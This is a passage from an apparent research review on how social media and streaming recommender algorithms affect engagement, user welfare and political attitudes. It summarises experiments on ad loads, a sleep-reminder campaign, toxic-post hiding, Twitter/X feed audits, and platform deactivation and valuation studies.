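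This result is precise by the standards of such surveys, but it does not rule out a meaningful harm. The data are compatible with ads costing the median user up to about $3 a month, or with a benefit of up to about $1.25. Facebook's revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month worldwide, and higher in Europe and North America. The estimate also describes one person losing the ads while everyone else keeps them. Because it is a median, it would barely change if a few people lost large sums to fraudulent ads. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta and had a financial interest in it.

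Outside researchers obtained a similar result without the company's help. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension on their computers. After recording six weeks of normal use, the extension hid most of the ads for some participants. For others, it replaced the ads Facebook had chosen for them with ads chosen for someone else. The extension kept both changes in place for an initial six weeks and then for about thirteen more.

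Hiding 82% of the ads raised time on Facebook by only 6% over the first six weeks, and the effect on overall engagement stayed small throughout the nineteen weeks of the experiment. Badly matched ads had a larger effect, and people who saw them spent 13% less time on the site in the long run. Yet neither change measurably affected how much money participants wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks. Either time spent on Facebook is a poor guide to how much people value it, or the survey was too small to detect the difference.

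Low sensitivity to ads benefits the company. In the researchers' model, a platform that maximises profit shows the most ads to the people whom ads put off least. Their data fit this pattern, since about two-thirds of the daily variation in the share of ads on Facebook came from stable differences between users. These data do not distinguish people who dislike the ads but keep scrolling from people who do not mind them.

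The study still gives some support to the advertising model. In its simulations, users were better off with ads than with a compulsory subscription, because they reacted much more strongly to a price in money than to more advertising. This comparison holds content quality constant, so it does not account for the argument from the theoretical models that advertising gives a platform a reason to show harmful but engaging posts.

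### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

All these experiments tested changes that companies could judge by whether people used the service more. In 2022, however, one of China's largest short-video platforms tested a campaign whose declared purpose was to make people use it less. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the test in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The platform had over 400 million daily users, who spent an average of about 1.8 hours a day on it. It asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The campaign was good publicity, but the platform also had a commercial reason to want rested users, who might be less likely to quit the app eventually.

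The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a small constant to the score of every sleep-reminder video:

Score = f(user, video, context) + b

The platform has not disclosed the size of the bonus, b. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear in the feed but did not guarantee it, and it ended for each user once one reminder had appeared. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 treated users and 100,000 controls, all of them active on the first day. About 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the controls.

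| Use by the treatment group, compared with controls | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All use of the app | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear difference |
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% through week eight |
| Live-stream viewing | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These averages include the many treated users who never received a reminder. Among those who received one because of the experiment, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%. That is a large effect for a clip of under thirty seconds in an app that serves about 400 videos a day.

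Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to what the recommender learned. If the software underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them and so gathers little evidence that would correct the mistake. If it also changes its policy only when the evidence is strong enough, the error can last indefinitely. The campaign showed people a celebrity whom the software would otherwise have left out, which the researchers call forced exploration. People's reactions supplied new evidence, and the software went on to recommend related videos after the bonus had ended.

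Several findings fit this explanation. The increase in use outlasted the campaign, so a brief reaction to the novelty of the videos would not explain it. The mix of recommendations also changed. Games' share of the feed rose by about 3.9% relative to the control group, and books' share fell by 2.4%. In general, a category gained more if it had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in users' feeds before the experiment.

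The researchers also considered whether the reminders had simply worked as advertisements for celebrities. If so, the increase in people's likelihood of watching recommended videos should have been largest in related categories. It appeared in almost every category and had no clear connection with celebrity content. Live-stream viewing, which relies on a different system, did not change, so people liking the platform more in general is not an obvious explanation either, though Luo and colleagues cannot rule it out.

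The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, because the researchers inferred from the feeds that the recommender had revised its estimates. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5% in the campaign week and 0.6% in the following eight weeks, much less than the share of games. It should have risen most if the recommender had mainly learned that people liked celebrities. The theory also predicts the largest changes for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

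Another possible explanation is habit, since people who stayed up later during the campaign may have kept doing so. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so extra viewing at 3 a.m. could have changed the mix of videos they received. Separate results for daytime and late-night feeds would help to settle this. Because users were assigned at random, the rise in use is much more certain than any explanation of it. If the controls' feeds also changed because of what the software learned from treated users, the true effect was larger.

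A company that judges changes by engagement would count this campaign as a success. The rise in late-night use counted as a failure only because the platform had said in advance that it wanted less. Total use stayed higher for six weeks and then returned to about the control group's level, with no sign over two months that tired users were leaving. It is unknown whether users were worse off, because nobody asked them or measured their sleep. Some may have found videos they liked better and others may have regretted staying up late, but usage data cannot distinguish the two groups.

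### What Netflix's engagement figures measure

Netflix is a useful comparison because a subscription service doesn't need people to watch late into the night to sell advertising, although Netflix now sells some ads too. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much Netflix's recommender adds to viewing by fitting a model of viewers' choices to the records of two million American users and about 7,000 titles. They checked the model's predictions against an experiment that changed how often Netflix recommended certain kinds of title. The predicted and measured patterns of switching between titles had a correlation of 0.86.

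The model then simulated three simpler recommenders. A method like the one Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce engagement by 4%. Recommending the same popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%, and choosing titles at random by 16%. Most of the engagement that recommendations add comes from matching titles to the right viewers, and much less comes from the prominence that any recommended title gets.

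A more recent experiment had broadly similar results. From February to April 2025, Netflix withheld all new improvements to its recommender from part of a group of 8,559,252 subscribers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60 days the improved system increased total viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

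Aridor and colleagues come close to reading these results as gains for viewers, because in their model people watch a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else. This argument from revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they do, is plausible for someone who picks a film for the evening. It is less plausible for someone watching the sixth episode of a series at one in the morning, whose choice may come from the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

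Zielnicki and colleagues are more careful. They treat engagement and variety as good indicators of how valuable recommendations are to the firm, because both correlate with satisfaction and retention. They "refrain from making precise claims" about viewers, since a recommendation might raise viewing in several ways, with different consequences for welfare. This restraint is more notable because nearly everyone who wrote the two studies worked for Netflix.

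### Harms that more time would not reveal

Reversals like YouTube's appear to be uncommon. Netflix researchers examined 200 A/B tests and found that the results at two weeks and at two months would have led to the same launch decision in 95% of cases. Microsoft looked for experiments in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. Most of the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted thought publications exaggerate the problem because a reversal makes a better story. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality, aggressive selling in games and some price tests.

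That supports using short tests to forecast business results, but it leaves the question of harm open. Changes that raise engagement may seldom hurt users, or they may hurt users without making them leave. A test that tracks only use will give the same result in both cases, however long it runs.

Rare but severe harms are especially hard to detect. Suppose that a change to a feed with a billion users exposes one user in 10,000 to a scam each month, and that each victim loses $500, for a total of $50 million a month. Even if all the victims left at once, the number of users would fall by only 0.01%, a fiftieth of the dip in watch time that YouTube measured after three weeks. A company could detect the harm by counting fraud reports or asking users about losses, but more weeks of engagement data would not help much.

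The long tests that do exist are also unrepresentative, because teams usually stop an experiment early if the results look very bad or very good, and they reserve expensive holdouts for their most important changes. Short tests overrepresent heavy users and may miss people who seldom open the app, some of whom may stay away because of the problem under study.

The evidence is also limited by what gets published. Sigerson and colleagues found little systematic public data on how effects develop over time, and several of the best-known cases are successes that a company's own staff chose to describe. Other tests have become known only through leaks and lawsuits. Proposals to require long-term holdouts could make more results public, but a holdout that recorded only daily users would still miss nearly all of the $50 million.

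## Outside experiments and audits on social media feeds

Outside researchers can test changes to posts without a platform's help, as the Facebook advertising experiment did for ads with a browser extension. They can also ask volunteers about things that usage data do not show, such as whether they wanted to see a post and how it made them feel. Much of this work concerns Twitter, now X, because its users can choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which researchers can compare.

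### Hiding toxic posts

In July 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 742 social media users in the United States, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. For two weeks, a browser extension only recorded what they saw. For the next six weeks, without notice, it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 of them. A machine-learning model estimated the share of human raters who would call each text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid everything that scored above 0.3, usually within half a second, and the next post moved up to fill the gap.

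The experiment hid about 7% of the content that the three sites sent to the treated users, which lowered the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. The platforms' software could not detect the hiding and kept sending these users as much toxic material as it sent the control group. The experiment therefore measures how people react to a less toxic feed, but not how a recommender would adapt if a company made the same change itself.

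Treated users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer advertisements and opened the site less often. The experiment was too small to show whether they also spent less time on Twitter, since the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 7%. At 2022 advertising prices, the lost impressions were worth roughly 70 cents per treated user over the six weeks, or about $70 million for a platform with 100 million such users.

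Some of the lost time went to competitors. Treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22%, on 38 related websites where the extension hid nothing. Most of the added time went to other social networks such as Reddit. A company that cleaned up its feed when its competitors did not would therefore lose some of its users' time to them.

The extension did not alter participants' own posts, yet the average toxicity of what they posted fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. An A/B test that compared the two groups' activity would also miss this benefit to other people, because it would record only the lost minutes and advertisements.

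Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to an earlier experiment that reduced like-minded content on Facebook without reducing time spent, which suggests that interfering with a feed tuned for engagement does not always lower engagement. They also ran a second experiment, without a platform. They showed posts to 4,120 people, varied how many of the posts were toxic, and recorded who clicked to read the comments, which earned them nothing extra. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, an increase of 18%. Curiosity seems to explain at least part of the effect.

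The same people also stated how much money they would want for reading similar posts in a later task. Their answers gave mixed evidence on welfare. There was only suggestive evidence that they wanted more for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one. Profanity made no measurable difference to the amount they wanted, and they found the profane post more entertaining than a cleaner version. Toxicity scores penalize both hate and profanity, so a platform that hid everything above a threshold would remove some posts that readers enjoy. The paper's abstract, revised by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in May 2026, still reports the effect on curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

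A later experiment found that hiding toxic posts can worsen users' mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and measured participants' anxiety and depression with standard questionnaires. Symptoms rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of participants with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar share of posts at random in another group had no measurable effect on mental health, so the removal of posts alone does not explain the result.

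Treated users also felt lonelier. The harm was greater among people who saw more posts from peers, and close to zero among people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is more about topics than personal ties. The researchers infer that even hostile exchanges give people a sense of company and help them learn what those around them care about.

This finding needs replication. It rests on 664 of the 1,394 people who completed the first survey, although the treated and control groups dropped out at similar rates. It also covers only people who read toxic posts, not the people the posts attack. But if it holds, some of the engagement that Facebook lost in the earlier experiment may have reflected something its users valued. A fall in engagement would then partly indicate a real loss to users, and a company could not assume that its most hostile posts only harmed the people who read them.

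### What Twitter's algorithm selected

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users directly whether they wanted to see particular posts, which a toxicity score cannot show. In February 2023, they collected feeds from 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once. For each user, they recorded the first ten tweets in the algorithmic feed and, at the same time, the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all of them in random order. The chronological feed already reflects whom people choose to follow, so any difference between the two feeds shows what the algorithm adds to that choice.

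Milli and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. The table shows some of the differences between the two feeds.

| Users' ratings | Algorithmic feed compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
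| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means that the average algorithmic feed expressed more anger than about 68% of chronological feeds. Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75, which corresponds to 77%. The algorithm left readers feeling more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its ranking for effects on retention.

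The last two rows are the most relevant to commercial objectives. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so predicted engagement had some value as a guide to what they wanted. But they liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithmic feed kept people on the site longer. A company that measured only time spent, or even average satisfaction, would have found nothing wrong.

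Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* and put the share of left-leaning participants at 77%. However, the increases in partisanship and hostility appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users, so the imbalance does not explain them.

The timing may matter more, because Elon Musk had bought Twitter only months before. Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted whose tweets they received. Musk's account appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds and in 179 of the algorithmic ones. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility under the algorithm, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for verification status, agitating posts and attention from Musk. The audit's results may therefore partly reflect Musk's prominence as well as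 ranking by engagement.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same platform in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*. In late 2023, they had 243 users spend one week with each feed. The algorithmic feed contained less news, but the news came from less extreme and slightly more reliable sources, and it matched the reader's politics less closely. These findings are compatible with those of Milli and colleagues, who rated the tweets themselves rather than the news sites they linked to, because a feed can show fewer links to partisan websites while also showing more angry posts by individuals.

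Wang and colleagues also found that people's opinions of the platform stayed much the same when their feeds changed. A company that periodically asks users how they feel about the service as a whole may therefore not notice when its feed gets better or worse.

### How replies can work against users' values

Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a like, and people often reply to object. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects a feed. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active X users whose mix of ethnicity, gender and party matched national quotas. Participants completed a survey on 19 basic values, including tolerance and hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's feeds on the same values, according to Stanford's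 *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*.

Posts from accounts that people followed generally matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with those values. The researchers trace this to people giving most of their likes to posts they agreed with but often replying to posts they disagreed with. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to the passages quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes. Someone who argued with a post was therefore likely to be shown more posts like it.

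*Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, in Fast Company Middle East, reports that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers' data suggest that Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to. Epstein told 404 Media that X may also contain more right-wing posts.

Because the study was observational, it cannot show what would have happened if X had given replies less weight. X later made a related change, in July 2026, by giving extra weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August. He said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that the company had known angry replies brought people more of it. By his account, the July change reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, though outsiders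 cannot check that figure. If it is roughly right, X was able to interpret replies more accurately while keeping engagement as its objective, so the earlier harm came at least partly from a misinterpretation that the company could correct.

People sometimes want to see posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares about nature, for example, may want to know that a politician plans to drain a wetland so they can object. The mismatch that Epstein and colleagues measured is therefore weaker evidence of harm than users saying directly that they did not want to see a post.

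### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used those direct answers to build an alternative feed. Each user had said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each of about twenty they were shown. The researchers scored a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, and kept the ten tweets with the highest scores, choosing at random among ties. The tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those Twitter's algorithm had selected, and they left readers happier.

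The new feed was also more politically agreeable to users. It was less partisan almost entirely because it showed them fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile because it showed them fewer attacks on their own side. The share of tweets attacking their opponents stayed about the same. Users felt about the same toward their opponents after seeing either the new feed or the algorithmic one.

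A small change largely removed this side effect. With only three possible answers, many tweets tied, so the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile towards the reader's opponents. That greatly reduced hostile content without giving users more material from their own side. Both versions drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had selected. A platform with a much larger pool might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

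Whether stated preferences should take priority over behaviour is a harder question. People may say they want calm, informative posts because it sounds respectable. They may also tire of a half-hour survey, and they don't have to live with the feed their answers would produce. X users could turn the algorithm off, so their behaviour seems to show a preference for it. But the algorithmic feed was the default, and 24% of the 4,965 people in a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had still chosen the chronological one. The other 76% presumably included people who had never thought about the choice as well as people who preferred the algorithm.

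The argument for stated preferences is strongest where people's behaviour has an obvious explanation other than preference, as with angry replies. But asking about one tweet at a time misses what people want from the feed as a whole. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, a 2026 study of young adults, found that participants weighed a news feed's overall diversity and balance. Someone may want a few tweets from political opponents but not ten in a row, which yes-or-no answers about each tweet cannot show. Questions about the whole feed might have produced a less one-sided result. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users could instead rank by broad values, and the order they chose did not correlate with the platform's own.

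Some people may also want an agreeable feed after careful thought, and by the standard of user welfare, that feed serves them well. Any harm would fall on others, for example if citizens understood their opponents less. A ranking that followed each user's wishes perfectly would still not account for that harm.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

The most direct way to measure a ranking algorithm's effects on users is to remove it for some of them. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. The researchers detected no change in polarisation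 or political attitudes.

The chronological feed reduced one kind of unwelcome content but increased another, so it is a useful comparison but not a harmless alternative. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a large-scale experiment in India on an app similar to TikTok. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite it as showing, like the Meta study, that algorithms raise both engagement and exposure to uncivil content.

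In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on X without the company's help and found that the algorithm did change opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned participants to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Since 1,206 of the 4,965 participants had been using the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations.

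| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, anti-Zelensky sentiment was 41% for those who switched to the algorithmic feed and 33% for those who did not. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change. That part of the experiment had three times as many participants, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

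The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow, so someone who turns it off after years of use still follows accounts it helped them find. X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. It also favoured conservative posts. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing in a chronological feed. After the experiment, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

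This may explain why the Meta study found no effect on attitudes, since it only turned the algorithm off. But X in 2023 also had a different owner, different content and more political discussion than Facebook or Instagram in 2020. Neither study found a change in polarisation. The effects on X appeared in views about current events and policy priorities, which may shift more easily than party loyalty.

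The people who had chosen X's chronological feed were also somewhat older and better educated than the others, and they used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and still found the asymmetry, but they could not rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger wish for control. To rule that out, a researcher would have to turn the algorithm on for people who had not chosen to avoid it.

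The experiment shows that an algorithm can raise engagement and change what people believe without measurably improving their wellbeing. A move to the right is not a harm in itself, and the people who shifted may well endorse their new opinions. A company that removed its algorithm from a random group of existing users would underestimate the algorithm's effects, because those users would still follow the accounts it had led them to.

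All these experiments changed the feeds of individuals while everyone else used the platform as before. If X removed its algorithm for all users, writers would no longer gain reach by provoking replies, and they might write differently. The algorithm's full effect could therefore be larger than these experiments can measure.

### Automated test accounts

Researchers can study a feed without recruiting people by programming automated accounts, known as sock puppets, to watch, click and follow in set ways. This gives them close control over the behaviour the recommender learns from. Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained such accounts on YouTube to imitate viewers with five political leanings, from left to right, and then examined the recommendations the accounts received. Audits of this kind suggested that YouTube favoured content that fitted users' views and, according to Wang and colleagues'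 review, that it led a small proportion of politically extreme users towards more extreme material.

Automated test accounts have no interests of their own, which is the weakness of this method. When an account clicks on every recommendation, where it ends up depends partly on a rule that no person follows. Real viewers get bored, search for something else or close the app. Milli and colleagues note that, in later studies, people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many had gone looking for them.

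Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used pairs of YouTube accounts to estimate what the recommender adds to a user's own taste. As Efstratiou and colleagues describe the method, one account behaves like a real user while the other follows the algorithm's recommendations at random, and the difference between them gives the estimate. But the second account still doesn't choose videos according to any preference, and neither account can show whether a person would regret watching them.

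Test accounts are particularly hard to design for TikTok because the researcher must decide how long the account will watch each video. TikTok's algorithm predicts watch time, according to a 2021 press report that Milli and colleagues cite. Suppose the account watches every video about extreme dieting to the end and skips all the others. If its feed fills with dieting videos, the researcher has shown that TikTok will supply such a feed to anyone who behaves that way. This is useful to know, especially when it would be wrong to run the test on a vulnerable teenager, but it does not show how many teenagers behave that way or how many would scroll past the tenth such video.

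Results from test accounts can also fail to hold for real users. Earlier audits that used test accounts on Twitter had suggested that the algorithm slightly favoured low-quality news sources and might widen partisan differences. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that real users would see more congenial and less reliable news in the algorithmic feed, but found that the news was less congenial and more reliable. Twitter had changed owners between the earlier audits and this study, so the difference may not be due to the use of test accounts, but it is a good reason to check such findings with human volunteers.

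### Small samples, desktop data and changing platforms

Experiments with volunteers are also limited because browser extensions of this kind work on computers but not in phone apps. Participants in the toxic-content experiment said that 61% of their Twitter use and 56% of their Facebook use was on a computer, so the extension hid only about 4.4% of everything they saw on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook. They might have compensated by using their phones more, but they also posted less from Twitter's mobile app, which suggests that they did not. The results provide little evidence about people who use social media almost entirely on a phone, where a feed fills the screen and is always within reach.

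People who agree to install an extension may differ from those who refuse. In a randomised experiment, this does not bias the comparison between the randomised groups, but it limits how far the result applies to everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking people to change a setting on X and making the extension optional. This meant relying mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had kept to the assigned feed, and 85% said they mostly or always had.

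Samples of a few hundred people are also likely to miss rare harms such as fraud, and Milli and colleagues excluded advertisements from their audit. These studies therefore provide good evidence about hostile and unwanted posts, which most users see often, but almost none about fraud.

Platforms also change while researchers are studying them. X can alter its algorithm during an experiment without telling anyone. The comparison would remain fair because the change would affect both groups, but the result would describe a mixture of versions. The feed can also change before the results are published. Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds in the autumn of 2024 and published in August 2026, a month after X had changed how it weighted replies. Their study is better evidence of what happens when a feed rewards all replies equally than of what X shows people now. Only someone with access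 to the company's own records could measure the current feed as it changes.

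## What people say and pay: deactivation studies, valuations and surveys

Feed experiments show how people react to different posts, but not whether they are better off with the platform than without it. To find out, researchers ask people what a service is worth to them, pay some of them to give it up, or survey them about what they saw there and what they regret.

### Putting a price on a free service

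Most people pay nothing for TikTok, so economists can't infer its value from a price. They ask people the least money they would accept to give it up for a few weeks, and they make the offer real, as in the study of Facebook's ads. A computer draws a sum at random. If the sum is at least the minimum the person named, the person receives all of it and has to stay off the service. Otherwise, the person keeps the service and gets no money.

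Under these rules, people do best by stating the lowest amount they would really accept. Someone whose true minimum is $40 may miss a worthwhile offer of $50 if they ask for $60, or may have to give up the service for only $30 if they ask for $20.

The lowest payment a person says they would accept to give up a service reflects what it is worth to them while everyone else stays on it. That amount is weak evidence of whether people are better off because the service exists.

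### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured the two values separately in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked users of TikTok or Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked the users to suppose that every other participating student at their university had also received an offer to leave, and repeated the question. Finally, each student chose whether to keep things as they were or have all participating students deactivate, themselves included. Further choices established how much money each student would give up, or would need, for everyone to leave.

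The table gives current users' average answers, from *Product market traps in social media*, a summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026).

| Value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Others also receive an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | −$24 | −$6 |

The minus signs mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave. But users disagreed a lot. 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus, compared with only 46% of Instagram users.

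A little algebra shows how both answers can be true of the same person. Let U(on) be a student's welfare when using TikTok along with everyone else, and U(off) the student's welfare as the only one without it. Set welfare in a campus without TikTok at zero. The experiment then gives

U(on) − U(off) = $55

U(on) − 0 = −$24

so U(off) = −$79. The average user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had TikTok, but would be $79 worse off as the only one to quit. For Instagram, the cost of being the only one to quit comes to $53.

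A company's records reflect only the first equation. People join, stay, watch advertisements or pay for a subscription according to how much better it is for them to be on the platform than off it while others are on. That difference would also be $55 if TikTok gave each user $55 of pleasure and staying away did them no harm. Revenue and retention would be the same in both cases, even in a holdout that ran for years.

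The company can also widen the gap by making life worse for people who stay off the app. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without accounts, and that X hides full threads. If such a feature lowers U(off) by $10, it raises demand as much as a $10 improvement in the app. Some of this harm falls on people without accounts, who don't appear in the engagement figures. In the experiment, 83% of the students who didn't use TikTok would have paid something for the campus to leave it.

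The researchers asked other students similar questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps. The students still placed a positive value on these apps when everyone would lose them. Only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. The negative values for TikTok and Instagram are therefore unlikely to result from the wording of the questions or a general dislike of technology companies.

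The Maps result also helps to check whether generosity affected the answers. A student who chose a group deactivation knew that the researchers would pay the other students for leaving, so generosity could have encouraged that choice for Maps as well as for social media. The value of Maps was also somewhat lower in the collective question than in the individual one, so generosity or a dislike of phones may account for part of the drop for social media.

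It is uncertain how far the result applies beyond these students. In a draft paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report that only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users they approached agreed to take part, and that the main analysis covered 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users. Some refused because they feared missing out, so the sample may lack the people most attached to the platforms. The researchers promised to carry out a group deactivation only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. Instagram respondents put the chance of that at 45% on average, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's presence less.

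Students on a campus are also unusually closely connected. Of the Instagram users who wished the platform didn't exist, 76% said they stayed for fear of missing out, which may be a weaker motive for fifty-year-olds. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who favoured a month without it on campus. Some of that 60% may have wanted a shared break more than an end to TikTok. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that arranges such breaks, so they have an interest in the finding.

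### Time people would rather not have spent

A student can be caught in this way while spending exactly as long on Instagram as planned. Self-control is a separate problem. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that measured it. In 2020 the three economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements. An app on each participant's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

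Researchers paid people in one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of certain apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which indicates that use is partly habit.

Another group could set a daily time limit for each app, and the phone blocked the app once they reached it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which suggests that at least some of them didn't expect to stop when they wanted to without it.

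The researchers used these results to fit a model of how people choose to spend their time. They estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This excess use was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

An objective based on time spent counts all 48 minutes as a success, although people would have avoided them if they had been able to stick to their own plans. An advertising company that helped its users stick to their plans might lose close to a third of its impressions.

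People who overuse an app may still value it a great deal. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 27 cents for each excess hour. In their model, people benefit from the extra time, but by less than they give up for it. Across 254 million American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year. Estimates of a single platform's total benefit to Americans range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. These estimates hold other people's use constant, so they omit the cost that Bursztyn and colleagues found.

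The 31% may be too low for today's feeds, because short videos have spread since 2020 and weighting the sample to match the American population raised the estimate. It may also be too high, because the researchers guided people through setting their limits, and a setting buried in a menu would have had less effect. In their original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so the $4.20 probably understates what the limits were worth. This finding also makes it less likely that users foresee a compulsive app's effects and stay away.

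### How people feel after they leave

The largest deactivation study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), took place before the 2020 US election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of them $150 to deactivate for six weeks, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Because both groups took part in a deactivation, people's expectations were less likely to create a difference between them. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

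Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations. That would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It is roughly a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as mindfulness training. An earlier four-week Facebook deactivation improved a broader index by 0.09 standard deviations.

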